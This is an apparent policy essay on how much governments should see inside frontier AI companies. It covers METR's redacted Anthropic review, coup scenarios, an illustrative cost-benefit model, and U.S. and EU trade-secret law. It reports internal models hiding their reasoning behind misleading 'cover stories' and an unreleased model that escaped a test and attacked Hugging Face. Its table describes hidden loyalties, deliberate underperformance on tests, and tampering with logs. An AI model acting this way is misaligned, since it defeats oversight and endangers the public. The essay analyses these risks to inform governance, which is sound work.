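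METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers could not check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a believable commercial reason, and it would also be a safety reason if the disclosures sped up the whole industry.

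Anthropic had already given the public a slightly different account from the one it kept private. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, it gave a central estimate just below two but added that the true figure could plausibly be higher (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

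The difference is small, but a factor of two matters in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company must watch for progress at twice its fastest earlier pace, if AI is plausibly the cause. In an amended stock market filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on progress it expected rather than progress it had observed.

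METR's estimate is uncertain, and Brinsa reports that an acceleration of 1.3 or three times would not have surprised its researchers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Anthropic deserves some credit for inviting METR in and letting it disclose where the redactions mattered. Redactions had been much less of a problem in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but the November study addressed a more commercially sensitive question.

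On 24 November, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been difficult to control in internal tests. The sources were anonymous, but there is some public evidence of the gap. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the scores of internal models rule out the view that progress has been steady apart from one jump, which someone could still argue from public models alone.

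People at both companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Keeping a model internal also doesn't settle who inside the company may use it, or for what. There is no public evidence that anyone at either company is planning to seize power, but outsiders would have trouble detecting the early steps of such a plan.

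### How inspection could help

Different steps towards a takeover would leave different traces, and a test of a model's abilities would reveal only some of them.

| Step | What an inspector could check | How the check could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A leader replaces staff with obedient AI | Whose orders the systems follow, what they refuse, and which decisions still need a person's approval | The leader changes the instructions after the inspection |
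| Someone gives a model a hidden loyalty | Training data, computer code, and records of who changed them | AI wrote the code, and no person fully understands it |
| The model passes its loyalty to later generations | Which models helped to build which, and whether anyone has altered their weights since training | The tampering happened before the records began |
| A company keeps a decisive capability to itself | Test results for in-house models, and how much computing power each project uses | The model deliberately does badly in the test, or the company never mentions it |
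| The leader uses that capability | Logs of who used the model and what they asked it to do | The leader controls the logs, or acts before anyone reads them |

American government testing mostly helps with the fourth step, and only if a company submits its in-house models. A company that never plans to release a model has little reason to volunteer it for review under Executive Order 14409.

California's SB 53, which was not yet in force when Forethought complained that companies had no duty to disclose what their in-house models could do, covers internal use. But the risk summaries the state receives under it do not show whose orders a model obeys. Other laws may also cover internal use without appearing to. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and found that most used the word "deploy" in a way that could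 include it.

Inspectors may also find the models harder to interpret. Researchers have often monitored a model by making it write out its reasoning before it acts. Mills reports that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden that reasoning or produced a misleading "cover story". An inspector checking a model for loyalty to a particular person therefore could not rely on the model's own explanation alone, although this behavior is not itself evidence of such loyalty.

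Information could matter more here than in most of the government's disputes with developers. A government that wanted to stop a secret takeover would have plenty of power, including police who could arrest the plotters, but could not use it against a plot it did not know about.

### "Too speculative"

Forethought's scenarios depend on AI much more capable than anything that existed in April 2025, as Forethought acknowledged. The first two risk factors also require AI to do a lot of the work in companies, governments or armies. A sceptic can reasonably ask why a government should collect sensitive information now, and risk its misuse, to prevent a crime that nobody can yet commit.

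AI has advanced quickly since then, especially in hacking and research, but human researchers still matter. According to Chan and Huamani, METR understood in November that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without human help. An executive who wanted to build a hidden loyalty into an AI today would therefore probably need human accomplices, any of whom might reveal the plan. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", hints that AI could soon work more independently.

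The better reply to the sceptic is that inspectors cannot get the legal access, technical skill and records of earlier models they need in a few weeks. If they arrive after AI has replaced most of the researchers, they may have few people left to interview. This is a good reason to start keeping records and training inspectors early, but not for companies to hand over everything they know today.

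### "Companies don't have armies"

A chief executive with a superb AI model still has no soldiers, and Anthropic complied with the June shutdown order within hours. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 percent, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers want. Routes in which a company leader acts without a head of government account for only about 8 of those percentage points, mainly because a company must get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and stop it. The figures are partly gut estimates, but the reasoning is useful because it gives government visibility into companies as one reason the estimate is low.

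Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argued that a company might not need its own army. The leading developers are now only a few months apart. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a huge difference in ability, and the leader's models might be the only ones good enough to defend against the leader's models. The police and the army would then depend on that company. If its AI obeyed the chief executive instead of the normal chain of command, the government would in effect be relying on double agents. Alternatively, the company could keep its AI to itself and use it to develop advanced weapons.

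Forethought adds that a company with superior hacking skills might take over the army's robots and drones. It would need only some of them, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

An AI company seems more likely to gain military power by having an army depend on its software than by building an army of its own. Weapons factories need land, electricity and materials, which are hard to hide, whereas an existing army might willingly install one company's software everywhere. Buying from several suppliers would reduce the danger, but only while their models are about equally good.

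Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, with a third party checking that they comply. This would directly address exclusive access, but it would also give customers the models that some employees consider too dangerous to release. A few outside inspectors could examine those models without customers getting access to them, though someone has to decide whom the inspectors report to.

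### When the government is the plotter

Forethought names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies as the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. A head of state usually commands the army already. In one scenario, a country rushes robot soldiers into service during a crisis. The robots have been trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first, so some of them will follow an illegal order.

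That scenario fails the counterfactual test, because the head of state needs authority over the army, not privileged information about a developer. Privileged information does matter for exclusive access. A president who alone learns that a company has an unreleased model that can break into almost any network knows what to demand, and can demand it before Congress or the courts know the model exists. Forethought imagines a president who uses superior hacking abilities to take control of military robots after the legislature opposes him.

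The company might also cooperate with the government. nonplus ranks an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company as one of the two most likely routes to extreme concentration of power. The other is an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI. A confidential channel between a company and the president's office would protect the public if either side reported the other's wrongdoing, but it could also help them plan together.

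In the United States, government visibility into AI companies already favours the president, to whom the Super Intelligence Force reports directly. This arrangement could expose a rogue company but would offer little protection against a rogue president. Forethought therefore recommends informing not only the executive but also legislators from all major parties, independent auditors and many of the company's own employees. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence the company redacted. This would inform a body that can investigate the president but does not command the army.

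### Why a single project would raise the risk

Rival developers can partly check each other. If two companies have similar abilities, one company's models can look for hidden loyalties in the other's, and an army can use models from both so that neither company controls all its systems. Forethought argues that merging frontier research into one national project would remove these protections. Nobody outside the project would understand the newest techniques well enough to audit it. If the project audited itself, the AI systems doing the audit might share the hidden loyalties they were looking for.

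A single project would also have no competitors pushing it to offer its best models to customers, so a few officials could keep them to themselves for longer. If every ministry and military unit used its systems, one hidden loyalty or software flaw could affect them all at once.

Forethought accepts that centralisation might sometimes be necessary to reduce other dangers. In that case, it prefers a partnership with private companies to nationalisation, and favours having several organisations sell access to the project's models and having courts and legislators oversee the project. Government ownership would not by itself make secret internal use safe. Stix and colleagues note that many of their concerns would remain if companies merged with a government project or the state gradually took control of them, because the most capable models would still be used in secret.

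## Weighing government misuse against unchecked private power

Government officials who can see inside an AI company may discover that its leaders are secretly gathering power, but they may also abuse what they learn. Whether they should have this access depends on how bad each danger is and how much the access would reduce the first and increase the second.

### The two dangers side by side

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, ranked the groups he most feared would use AI to seize or abuse power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies that compete at the frontier, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has an obvious interest in putting companies last, but he gives a good reason. Companies have the most expertise and some reach huge numbers of users, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.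 Much of what a company would need to build to rule by AI would be illegal or at least very suspicious, while a government could build some of the same tools openly and justify them as national defence.

Amodei also worries that leaders of democracies could use AI to get around the safeguards that normally stop them from using the army and intelligence services against the public.

| Question | Government misuse | Private power grab |
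|---|---|---|
| Who could act? | A president, a cabinet member, an agency head, or one official with access to secrets | A chief executive or a few senior staff |
| What do they already control? | Police, armed forces, export controls, purchasing and secrecy rules | The best models, data centres, expert staff and popular products |
| How soon would others notice? | Within hours for a public ban; perhaps never for a private threat | Perhaps not for months, if the company uses the model only in-house |
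| Who could stop them? | Courts, Congress, voters and the press | The government, rival developers and the company's own staff |
| Could anyone undo the result? | Usually, for a ban or a lost contract; probably not, for a coup | Usually, for unfair business practices; probably not, for a coup |

These abuses vary greatly in scale, so it is misleading to compare the worst version of one danger with the mildest version of the other. Ordinary government misuse is much more likely than a corporate coup. In 2026 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, while there is no public evidence that any developer has tried to seize power. But the victims of ordinary misuse can often recover. Anthropic won an injunction about four weeks after the president's ban, and the June export controls lasted 18 days. Either danger could also end in a coup, after which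 there may be nobody able to undo the harm.

The checks on each side differ in how easily someone could remove them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considered whether to merge Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people). A merged project could have rules about sharing its models and limiting its own power, but its leaders could later drop them. Competing companies have to offer good models to survive, and this pressure does not depend on anyone keeping a promise. Forethought's best guess was that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though Forethought was very uncertain.

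Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that, if AGI might lead to a world government, it becomes more desirable for a coalition of democracies, rather than a private company, to run the first AGI project. This argument is compatible with concern about centralization. Elected governments may have a better claim to direct such a project, but a single project would still have few rivals able to check it.

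Reducing one danger can worsen others. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compared possible futures for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt AI development. They rated the risk of "lock-in", such as a permanent authoritarian regime, as high if the US government ran a national AI project and medium if private companies continued under light regulation. They thought the national project would be much better at keeping dangerous models away from terrorists but worse at avoiding war. They rated the risk of losing control of the AI as high in both cases. These ratings are subjective judgements, and a national project involves far more government control than testing does.

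### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how the answer can change with the quality of a government's checks:

net value of visibility = S + (p × C) − (g × M)

S is the safety harm that testing and reporting prevent. The term pC is the fall in the chance of a private power grab, p, multiplied by the harm a power grab would do, C. The term gM is the rise in the chance of government misuse, g, multiplied by the harm that misuse would do, M.

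In the invented numbers below, either abuse would do 1,000 units of harm, so the result does not depend on one being worse than the other. Under strong checks, courts are independent, legislators see the test results, and testers can report unwelcome findings without losing their jobs. Under weak checks, the president's allies control the information and nobody can easily overrule them.

| | Strong checks | Weak checks |
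|---|---|---|
| Safety harm averted (S) | 10 | 6 |
| Fall in the chance of a private power grab (p) | 2 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Value of that fall (p × C) | 20 | 10 |
| Rise in the chance of government misuse (g) | 1 percentage point | 4 percentage points |
| Cost of that rise (g × M) | 10 | 40 |
| **Net value of visibility** | **+20** | **−24** |

The benefits are smaller under weak checks because a government that replaces experts with loyalists will misread some of its tests and may ignore a power grab by a friend. Even with the full benefits of 10 and 20, the net value under weak checks would still be negative, at −10.

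The result is more sensitive to the kind of misuse. If we are mostly worried about officials cancelling contracts and delaying launches, setting M at 1,000 units is far too high. With M at 300, the expected harm under weak checks falls from 40 to 12, and visibility has a small net benefit of +4. Two people who agree about the probabilities can therefore reach opposite conclusions if one is imagining a vindictive procurement officer and the other a dictator.

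The value of S depends partly on what anyone can do with a warning. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) point out that Mythos was fairly easy to deal with, because a few weeks of early access may have been enough for defenders to patch their software. Developing a vaccine or stockpiling protective equipment takes much longer, so early knowledge of a model that could help design a pathogen would be more useful. Kristian Stout of ICLE, the free-market law and economics centre, doubts that reviewing every release is very useful. Stout thinks frontier models get better at finding software flaws gradually, so each new one adds less risk than the June executive order implies. That is a reason to review fewer models, but reviewing the most dangerous ones would be just as useful.

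Access also tends to outlast the government that obtained it. Suppose a country builds its testing system under strong checks, but there is an even chance that a later government will inherit it under weak ones. The average of +20 under strong checks and −24 under weak ones is −2, so a system that looks sensible today may be a poor choice over ten years. The country could improve those odds by making the checks harder to remove or by giving the system an expiry date.

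### When officials and companies are on the same side

The model's biggest omission is collusion. In the model, company leaders and officials are opponents, so anything the government learns makes a private power grab less likely. If the two sides are working together, a confidential channel between them could make a power grab more likely. If it raises the chance that they seize power jointly by 2 percentage points, and the harm from that is 1,000 units, expected harm rises by 20 units, which eliminates the whole benefit under strong checks.

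Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes a milder form of collusion that would not require anyone to plan a coup. A "chokepoint" is a point in an economic or information network where someone can control other people's access. The article argues that the June order could let the White House and the leading developers jointly control access to advanced AI. Officials would have favours to give out. The companies could use the state's authority and keep out potential competitors, which may be worth more to them than freedom from regulation.

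The order's wording allows this. It calls for officials to design the voluntary framework with AI developers and mentions no other group. It also sets no limit on how long a model may stay with trusted partners, so a developer and the government could in principle agree never to release it to the public.

So far, events have not gone that way, since GPT-5.6 soon reached the public and OpenAI complained openly about the delay. But this is reassuring only for models that a company wants to sell. If a company would rather keep a model for its own research, it and the government might both accept secrecy, and customers would not know what was being withheld.

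The model also treats visibility as a single quantity, although a test score and a list of unrepaired software flaws create quite different temptations. It leaves out how rival countries might respond and how developers react, even though the earlier disclosure model suggests that companies will share less if they expect misuse.

### How much does visibility add to a state's power?

Privileged information does not necessarily make the most difference with the worst governments. A few test results may hardly matter to a state that can already cancel contracts, ban exports and send in the police. That favors visibility, because only the *rise* in the chance of misuse counts against it. Suppose a government with weak checks has a 12 percent chance of seriously abusing its power over AI companies, and privileged information raises this to 16 percent, the 4-point rise in the table. If the government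 is so powerful that the chance is already 15 percent without the information, the information adds only one point, and the net value goes from −24 to +6.

For open punishment, the events of 2026 support the argument, since officials acted against Anthropic with powers they already had.

The argument is weaker for quiet pressure. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, thinks the main effect of the June order is to give officials "the option of intervention", despite its wording about voluntary cooperation. Once the NSA sees models before anyone else and has up to four weeks to consider them, its staff will realize they could intervene. Someone will brief a superior about an alarming feature. Officials can delay a release without forbidding it, by running the tests slowly or returning a call on Monday instead of Friday, which leaves the developer with no order to challenge in court.

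This is only a prediction about how officials would behave, but it is believable because it requires no bad motives. An official may lose their career for clearing a dangerous model but will probably face no consequences for delaying a harmless one by two weeks. Early access gives this choice to officials who would not otherwise have it. The June request to OpenAI shows that they need little formal power to cause such a delay.

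A government's existing powers also can't replace information about a secret plot inside a company. Visibility into the company may therefore do more to help a government detect a private power grab than to help it bully the company, but only if officials can see how the company uses its in-house models. Officials would learn very little about that from launch dates and customer lists, though both are very useful for rewarding friends and pressuring opponents.

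By this standard, the United States has made a poor trade. Its federal arrangements focus on models that are about to be released and on who gets them first. Leicht describes an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test without instruction and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review just before public release would have come too late to prevent it. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, responded to a series of such failures by calling for mandatory incident reports and more visibility into companies' internal use of AI. Officials could misuse those reports too, but the public would at least get some protection against private power.

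### Do better-informed governments overreact less?

Keeping a government ignorant might make it more dangerous. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that officials who have not prepared for a dangerous model may see no choice but to crack down on it or tolerate it. If civilian agencies lack the skills to respond, leaders will turn to the military and intelligence services, which prefer secrecy and central control and have little experience regulating domestic businesses. Leicht and Phillips-Robins call the likely result "governance by streetlight", in which officials regulate what they notice and miss what developers hide.

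Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed the June shutdown on a lack of preparation and expert staff, and called the new process "almost vibes-based", according to the business news site PYMNTS. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the administration did not seem to know what standards would make it comfortable with releasing a model as capable as Mythos.

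But the government knew something about Fable 5, because it had helped test the model's safeguards. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, reports that the officials who heard about Amazon's jailbreak had taken no part in the earlier evaluations, which may explain the contradiction. The testers worked in a different office from the officials with the power to act. More testing would not have helped unless Commerce officials had listened to the testers before sending the letter.

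A government can also collect information faster than it can understand it. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the administration cut CISA's staff by a third, forced out nearly all its senior career officials, and then gave the agency a role in designing the new tests. If nobody left at the agency can tell whether a frightening result is unusual, the result may do more to cause an overreaction than to prevent one.

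Even good tests produce false alarms. Suppose a test wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless models. A government that tests ten harmless models a year has about a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Testing no models would avoid false alarms but would also miss real dangers. Officials need time and expertise to check an alarming result before they act on it.

Nor does knowledge restrain an official with a grudge. The Pentagon knew Anthropic well, and still called it a security risk.

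Leicht explains June slightly differently, arguing that the administration overreacted because it "did not feel included". If that is right, developers can prevent some crackdowns by talking to officials early, even when they have nothing alarming to report. But officials who come to expect a say in every launch may punish the first company that does not offer them one.

Government overreach can also leave officials less informed. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that, after June, a developer that finds dangerous biological abilities in its next model may hesitate to tell the government. Officials would then lose time to prepare and would be more likely to panic when they found out. This seems to me the best argument for informing governments early. It applies to honest mistakes, if experts can reach the decision-makers, and it gives both companies and officials a reason to want a calm and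 predictable process.

### Should the review be compulsory?

Supporters of mandatory review point to the companies that would refuse a voluntary one. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that a voluntary system cannot bind a developer that is reckless, is controlled by a foreign adversary, or cooperates at first and later changes its mind. It accepts that many of AI's harms are hard to measure but argues that hacking is different, because a model either exploits a software flaw or fails to, so a law could set a threshold that testers can check.

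That is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can define a dangerous model, but it does not address the risk that officials will apply a sound test unfairly. Sexton, who also wants compulsory vetting, admits that this or a future administration could use its authority over releases as a weapon. But he argues that the White House already has a veto, and that a proper process would at least make it more predictable.

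Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, makes a similar reply to people who fear that companies or politicians would capture a new agency. Rasser says the June shutdown was set off by a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary, which nobody had independently validated. Rasser concludes that the system is already captured, and that an agency with its own legal protections could hardly be worse. The administration disputes that a phone call drove the decision, and the competitor, Amazon, is also a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to sabotage the company. Even so, without a formal process, such decisions can depend heavily on which executives have access to senior officials.

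An agency could be worse in one respect, though, because a statute that clearly authorised the government to block models would remove a legal obstacle for honest and dishonest officials alike. Officials now have to stretch old laws to stop a release, and courts may eventually strike down some of those efforts.

Libertarian and free-market writers put more weight on the danger of government misuse. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, expects any agency with power over releases to punish companies the administration dislikes. Londoño adds that the temptation is greater for AI than for medicines, because AI produces speech. Stout fears that only the richest developers could get through a slow review.

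Londoño nevertheless thinks the present informal system may be worse than a drug-style approval process. The Food and Drug Administration must at least give reasons tied to specific risks, follow known procedures and answer to Congress. Anthropic, by contrast, had to negotiate in private with officials who had published no standard. In October, Londoño wrote in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that limits on the government's power to punish AI companies were as urgent as limits on the companies themselves.

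These writers have a less convincing answer to private power. They rely heavily on competition, which works well against a company that overcharges its customers or sells them a bad model. It does much less against a company that stops selling its best model and uses it in secret, where someone outside the company still has to discover what it is doing.

### Leicht's case for dispersing control

Leicht thinks both camps are arguing about whether to permit government control of frontier AI when it will happen anyway. States have repeatedly taken charge of technologies that threatened their monopoly on force. They failed to control encryption in the 1990s, but frontier AI is easier to control because it depends on large data centres, scarce chips and the government's goodwill. A state could also use advanced AI to watch for anyone else trying to build it. Leicht expects controls to arrive through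 a series of crises in which officials overreach, retreat after protests, and keep some of the control they took.

The aftermath of the Fable shutdown fits that pattern, since the export controls ended but Anthropic's promises of earlier access remained. The White House's request to keep new models from British testers fits it less well, because the administration reversed that policy within weeks. State control may be likely to grow, but this is not certain, and assuming it is could discourage people from opposing bad measures they could defeat.

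Leicht's advice doesn't depend on the prediction being exactly right. He wants to spread control between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between the government and outside evaluators. After the Hugging Face incident, two private research groups, Redwood Research and METR, examined what had gone wrong. Leicht suspects that many people would have felt much worse if an overconfident intelligence agency had investigated instead. If outside evaluators become better at testing than the NSA, the agency will find it harder to claim that only it can do the job.

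In the illustrative model, dispersal mostly reduces g, the added chance of government misuse, because one official can no longer control both the evidence and the response. It should also make collusion harder, since more people would have to join in or keep quiet. But each additional body that holds secrets can leak them or respond slowly in an emergency. Dispersal will fail if all the bodies depend on the same president for their budgets, or on the same companies for their fees.

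### Conner's case for Congress

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress wants Congress to take control of the rules before they become hard to change. He mainly objects to any president having sole power over model releases, although his examples of possible abuse concern Trump. He still suggests that Congress may need to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, provided the administration discloses what it has done, courts can review it and, possibly, Congress can overrule it.

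This is close to what several of his opponents want. Londoño also asks for a statute with clear limits on regulators, and Rasser and Sexton want one that protects technical judgement from politics. They disagree mainly about whether developers should have to pass a review before every major release. Judging by the model, Congress should write the limits before the compulsory powers, or at the same time, because the more companies are forced to disclose, the more damage weak checks allow.

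The timing of legislation makes this tradeoff harder. In July, Leicht and Phillips-Robins thought Congress was unlikely to pass a major AI bill in 2026 and urged the executive branch to prepare without one. In his own essay, Leicht argues for passing an imperfect law soon, because laws written in a panic tend to give the president more power. He cites the Patriot Act, which passed within weeks of the September 11 attacks and greatly expanded government surveillance.

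The Congress elected in November 2026 may be more willing to regulate. But in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londoño points out that any bill must survive a possible veto from a president who says he prefers a light touch. Londoño sees this as an opening for a modest compromise. However, a president who can already hold back models informally may have little reason to sign a law that limits how he does it. Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both houses to impose those limits.

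## Legal limits on what governments may do with what they learn

American law restricts what officials may do with a company's secrets, but most of the restrictions are rules against disclosure, which bar officials from passing information to outsiders. Two other kinds of protection are use limitations, which bar the government from using the information for a new purpose, and rights of review, which require officials to justify their actions to someone who can overturn them.

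Suppose CAISI finds an embarrassing weakness in an unreleased model. An official who tells a competitor about it has disclosed a secret, but one who uses it to demand a lower price from the developer has not, so only a legal limit on how officials use the finding would help in that case. If the Commerce Department cites the finding in a private order blocking the release, the developer needs a judge who can examine the order.

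### Monsanto's pesticide data

The leading U.S. case on what the government may do with business secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1984. To sell a pesticide in the United States, Monsanto had to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit research on the pesticide's effects on health and the environment. The company had spent more than $23.6 million on this research and kept it under tight security because competitors could have used it too.

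Congress let the EPA consider one company's research when a competitor applied to sell a similar product, which saved the competitor from repeating the tests. In 1978, Congress also let the agency publish most of the safety research. Monsanto sued, arguing that the government was taking its property without paying for it, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

The Court agreed that a trade secret can be property. Whether the government had taken that property depended on the law in force when Monsanto handed over the research.

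| When Monsanto submitted the research | What the pesticide law said | Is later use or publication a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about how the agency could use or publish safety research | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The agency would not publish trade secrets, or use them for a competitor's application without consent | Yes, if it breaks that promise and the company does not get adequate compensation |
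| From 1 October 1978 | Ten years of exclusive use for research on new active ingredients, payment for some later uses, and public access to most safety research | No, if the agency keeps to those terms |

The test was whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that the EPA would keep its secrets. Before 1972 it did not, because the only protection was the Trade Secrets Act, a general criminal law against leaks, which the Court held was not a promise of confidentiality. Between 1972 and 1978 Monsanto did have that expectation, because the law explicitly promised confidentiality for research the company had marked as a trade secret. From October 1978 it no longer did, because it knew the less generous terms and accepted them in exchange for permission to sell its products.

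Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed about the early research. She pointed out that the Trade Secrets Act carried criminal penalties for officials, while the 1972 promise carried no penalty unless an official intended to defraud, so a company had at least as much reason to trust the older law. Her objection is fair, but developers have to plan around the majority's rule.

Monsanto could not stop the EPA from using its research, even if the use was a taking. The Supreme Court threw out a lower court's injunction because the company could sue for compensation afterwards.

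The case partly solves the problem Laffont and Tirole described, in which companies hide information because a government cannot bind its successors. A later government can break a promise of confidentiality, but it may have to pay compensation. A developer should therefore get an explicit promise before it hands over a model. If the secret federal framework contains one, the developer might be able to rely on it, but Monsanto's promise was in a statute, which is much harder for officials to rewrite than a framework.

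The ruling gives developers little protection against most of the misuse this report covers. The Court said a trade secret's value lies in the advantage it gives a company over its competitors, and an official who uses a developer's secret to spy on a journalist or pressure the developer gives competitors nothing. The Court also said that a company has no claim if publication reveals harmful side effects and customers stop buying the product. This helps public safety because the government could publish a finding that a model helps people make nerve agents without owing its developer for lost sales.

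A law that made companies submit models for testing before selling them would probably survive a similar challenge. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to apply the *Monsanto* reasoning to raisins, partly because *Monsanto* was about pesticides, which are dangerous. A model that can break into a hospital's network is also dangerous, so the *Monsanto* reasoning is more likely to apply to it.

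### Rules against leaks

The Trade Secrets Act applies to every federal employee. An official who reveals a company's trade secrets, operations or finances in a way "not authorized by law" can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their job. This should deter an employee from selling test results to a competitor. But another law can authorise a disclosure, and the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute.

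The Act also does not restrict how the government uses the information internally. In *Monsanto*, the Court noted that the Act forbids officials to publish, divulge, disclose or make known a secret, and that the EPA did none of these when it used one company's research to judge another's application. By the same reasoning, an agency could probably use a developer's test results in contract negotiations without violating the Act.

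Congress has been much stricter about unpublished government information that could move crop prices. Under a neighbouring section of the same criminal code, an official who leaks it or trades on it can go to prison for up to ten years. Congress could write a similar rule for the launch dates and test results of AI models, which would also help with the insider trading problem.

The US Freedom of Information Act normally gives the public a right to government records, but Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential business information obtained from others. Until 2019, an agency withholding information that a company had been required to submit often had to show that publication would cause the company substantial competitive harm. That year, in a case over a request by the Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, for the amount each shop received from the food stamp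 programme, the Supreme Court ruled that "confidential" just means private or secret. According to the Justice Department's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, information qualifies if its owner normally keeps it private and the government has given some assurance that it will do the same. The Court left open whether that assurance is always necessary.

Exemption 4 protects developers from competitors who file records requests, but it also makes it harder for the public to find out whether officials are treating developers fairly. The White House says it is withholding the names of trusted partners because they come from confidential customer lists, and names that companies keep private may well qualify for the exemption. Under the Justice Department's guidance, however, if an agency tells companies in advance that it will publish certain information, that information loses its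 confidential status when they submit it. The White House could announce that it will publish the names of future partners, and developers could decide whether to take part on those terms. The exemption is also a poor reason for withholding the framework itself, because the government did not obtain its own rules from a company.

### The law that limits use

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 sets the clearest American limit on how the government may use information it gets from AI developers. The Act protects companies from some lawsuits to encourage them to give the government evidence of cyberattacks and software flaws. In return, it restricts what officials may do with that information.

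The U.S. Code's *Sharing of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with the Federal Government* lets agencies keep and use the information they receive "solely for" certain purposes. They may use it to protect computer systems and identify threats or flaws, to prevent specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, to protect children, and to prosecute certain crimes such as fraud, espionage and trade secret theft. The law also bars governments at every level from using a company's reports to regulate its lawful activities, although the reports may inform general cybersecurity regulations. Agencies must be able to audit how their staff use the information and to punish employees who knowingly and wilfully break the rules.

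The Act would make it hard for the NSA to justify exploiting a flaw that a company had reported for repair. Congress seems to have anticipated some of this danger. The Department of Homeland Security runs the main system for receiving reports, and the president may add a second at another agency, but not at the Defense Department or the NSA. However, Homeland Security must automatically forward reports to several other departments, including Defense.

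The Act also covers only a small part of what the government learns about frontier AI. It covers software flaws and might cover some ways around a model's safeguards, but it normally would not cover a model's score on a biology test, a launch date or a customer list. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share threat information, thinks the current definitions could cover much of what is needed for AI but would benefit from an update.

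The Act is in force, but only through a series of short extensions. It first expired at the end of September 2025 and has lapsed several times since. The latest extension ends on 11 December 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A House spending bill of 8 December would extend it again, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026). If the Act lapses, its limits still apply to information that companies shared while it was in force, but not to anything they share afterwards.

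This uncertainty is a small test of whether companies share less when their legal protection is weak. Daniel said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that sharing had not changed much, although the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. The evidence is limited, because the Act also protects companies from lawsuits and they may care more about that than about the use limitation. But it suggests that companies that already share regularly may not stop as abruptly as we would expect from the earlier disclosure model.

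### Confidentiality in Europe and California

The EU AI Act tries to limit what officials collect as well as what they reveal. Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and exercising their powers, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. This is weaker than a closed list of permitted uses, but it leaves officials with less data to misuse.

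Deleting records can hinder later inspections. To find a hidden loyalty, for example, inspectors may need records of models that are several generations old. The AI Act would let them keep those records if they still needed them for that purpose, so they should define the purpose carefully at the start.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) objected that Article 78 protects companies too much, because the Act does not define "strictly necessary" and the standard sets too high a bar for regulators. This bar could be a serious problem when officials investigate how a company uses its in-house models, because they may not know which documents are necessary until they have seen them. Article 78 also lets European authorities exchange information with each other and with foreign regulators that have promised adequate confidentiality.

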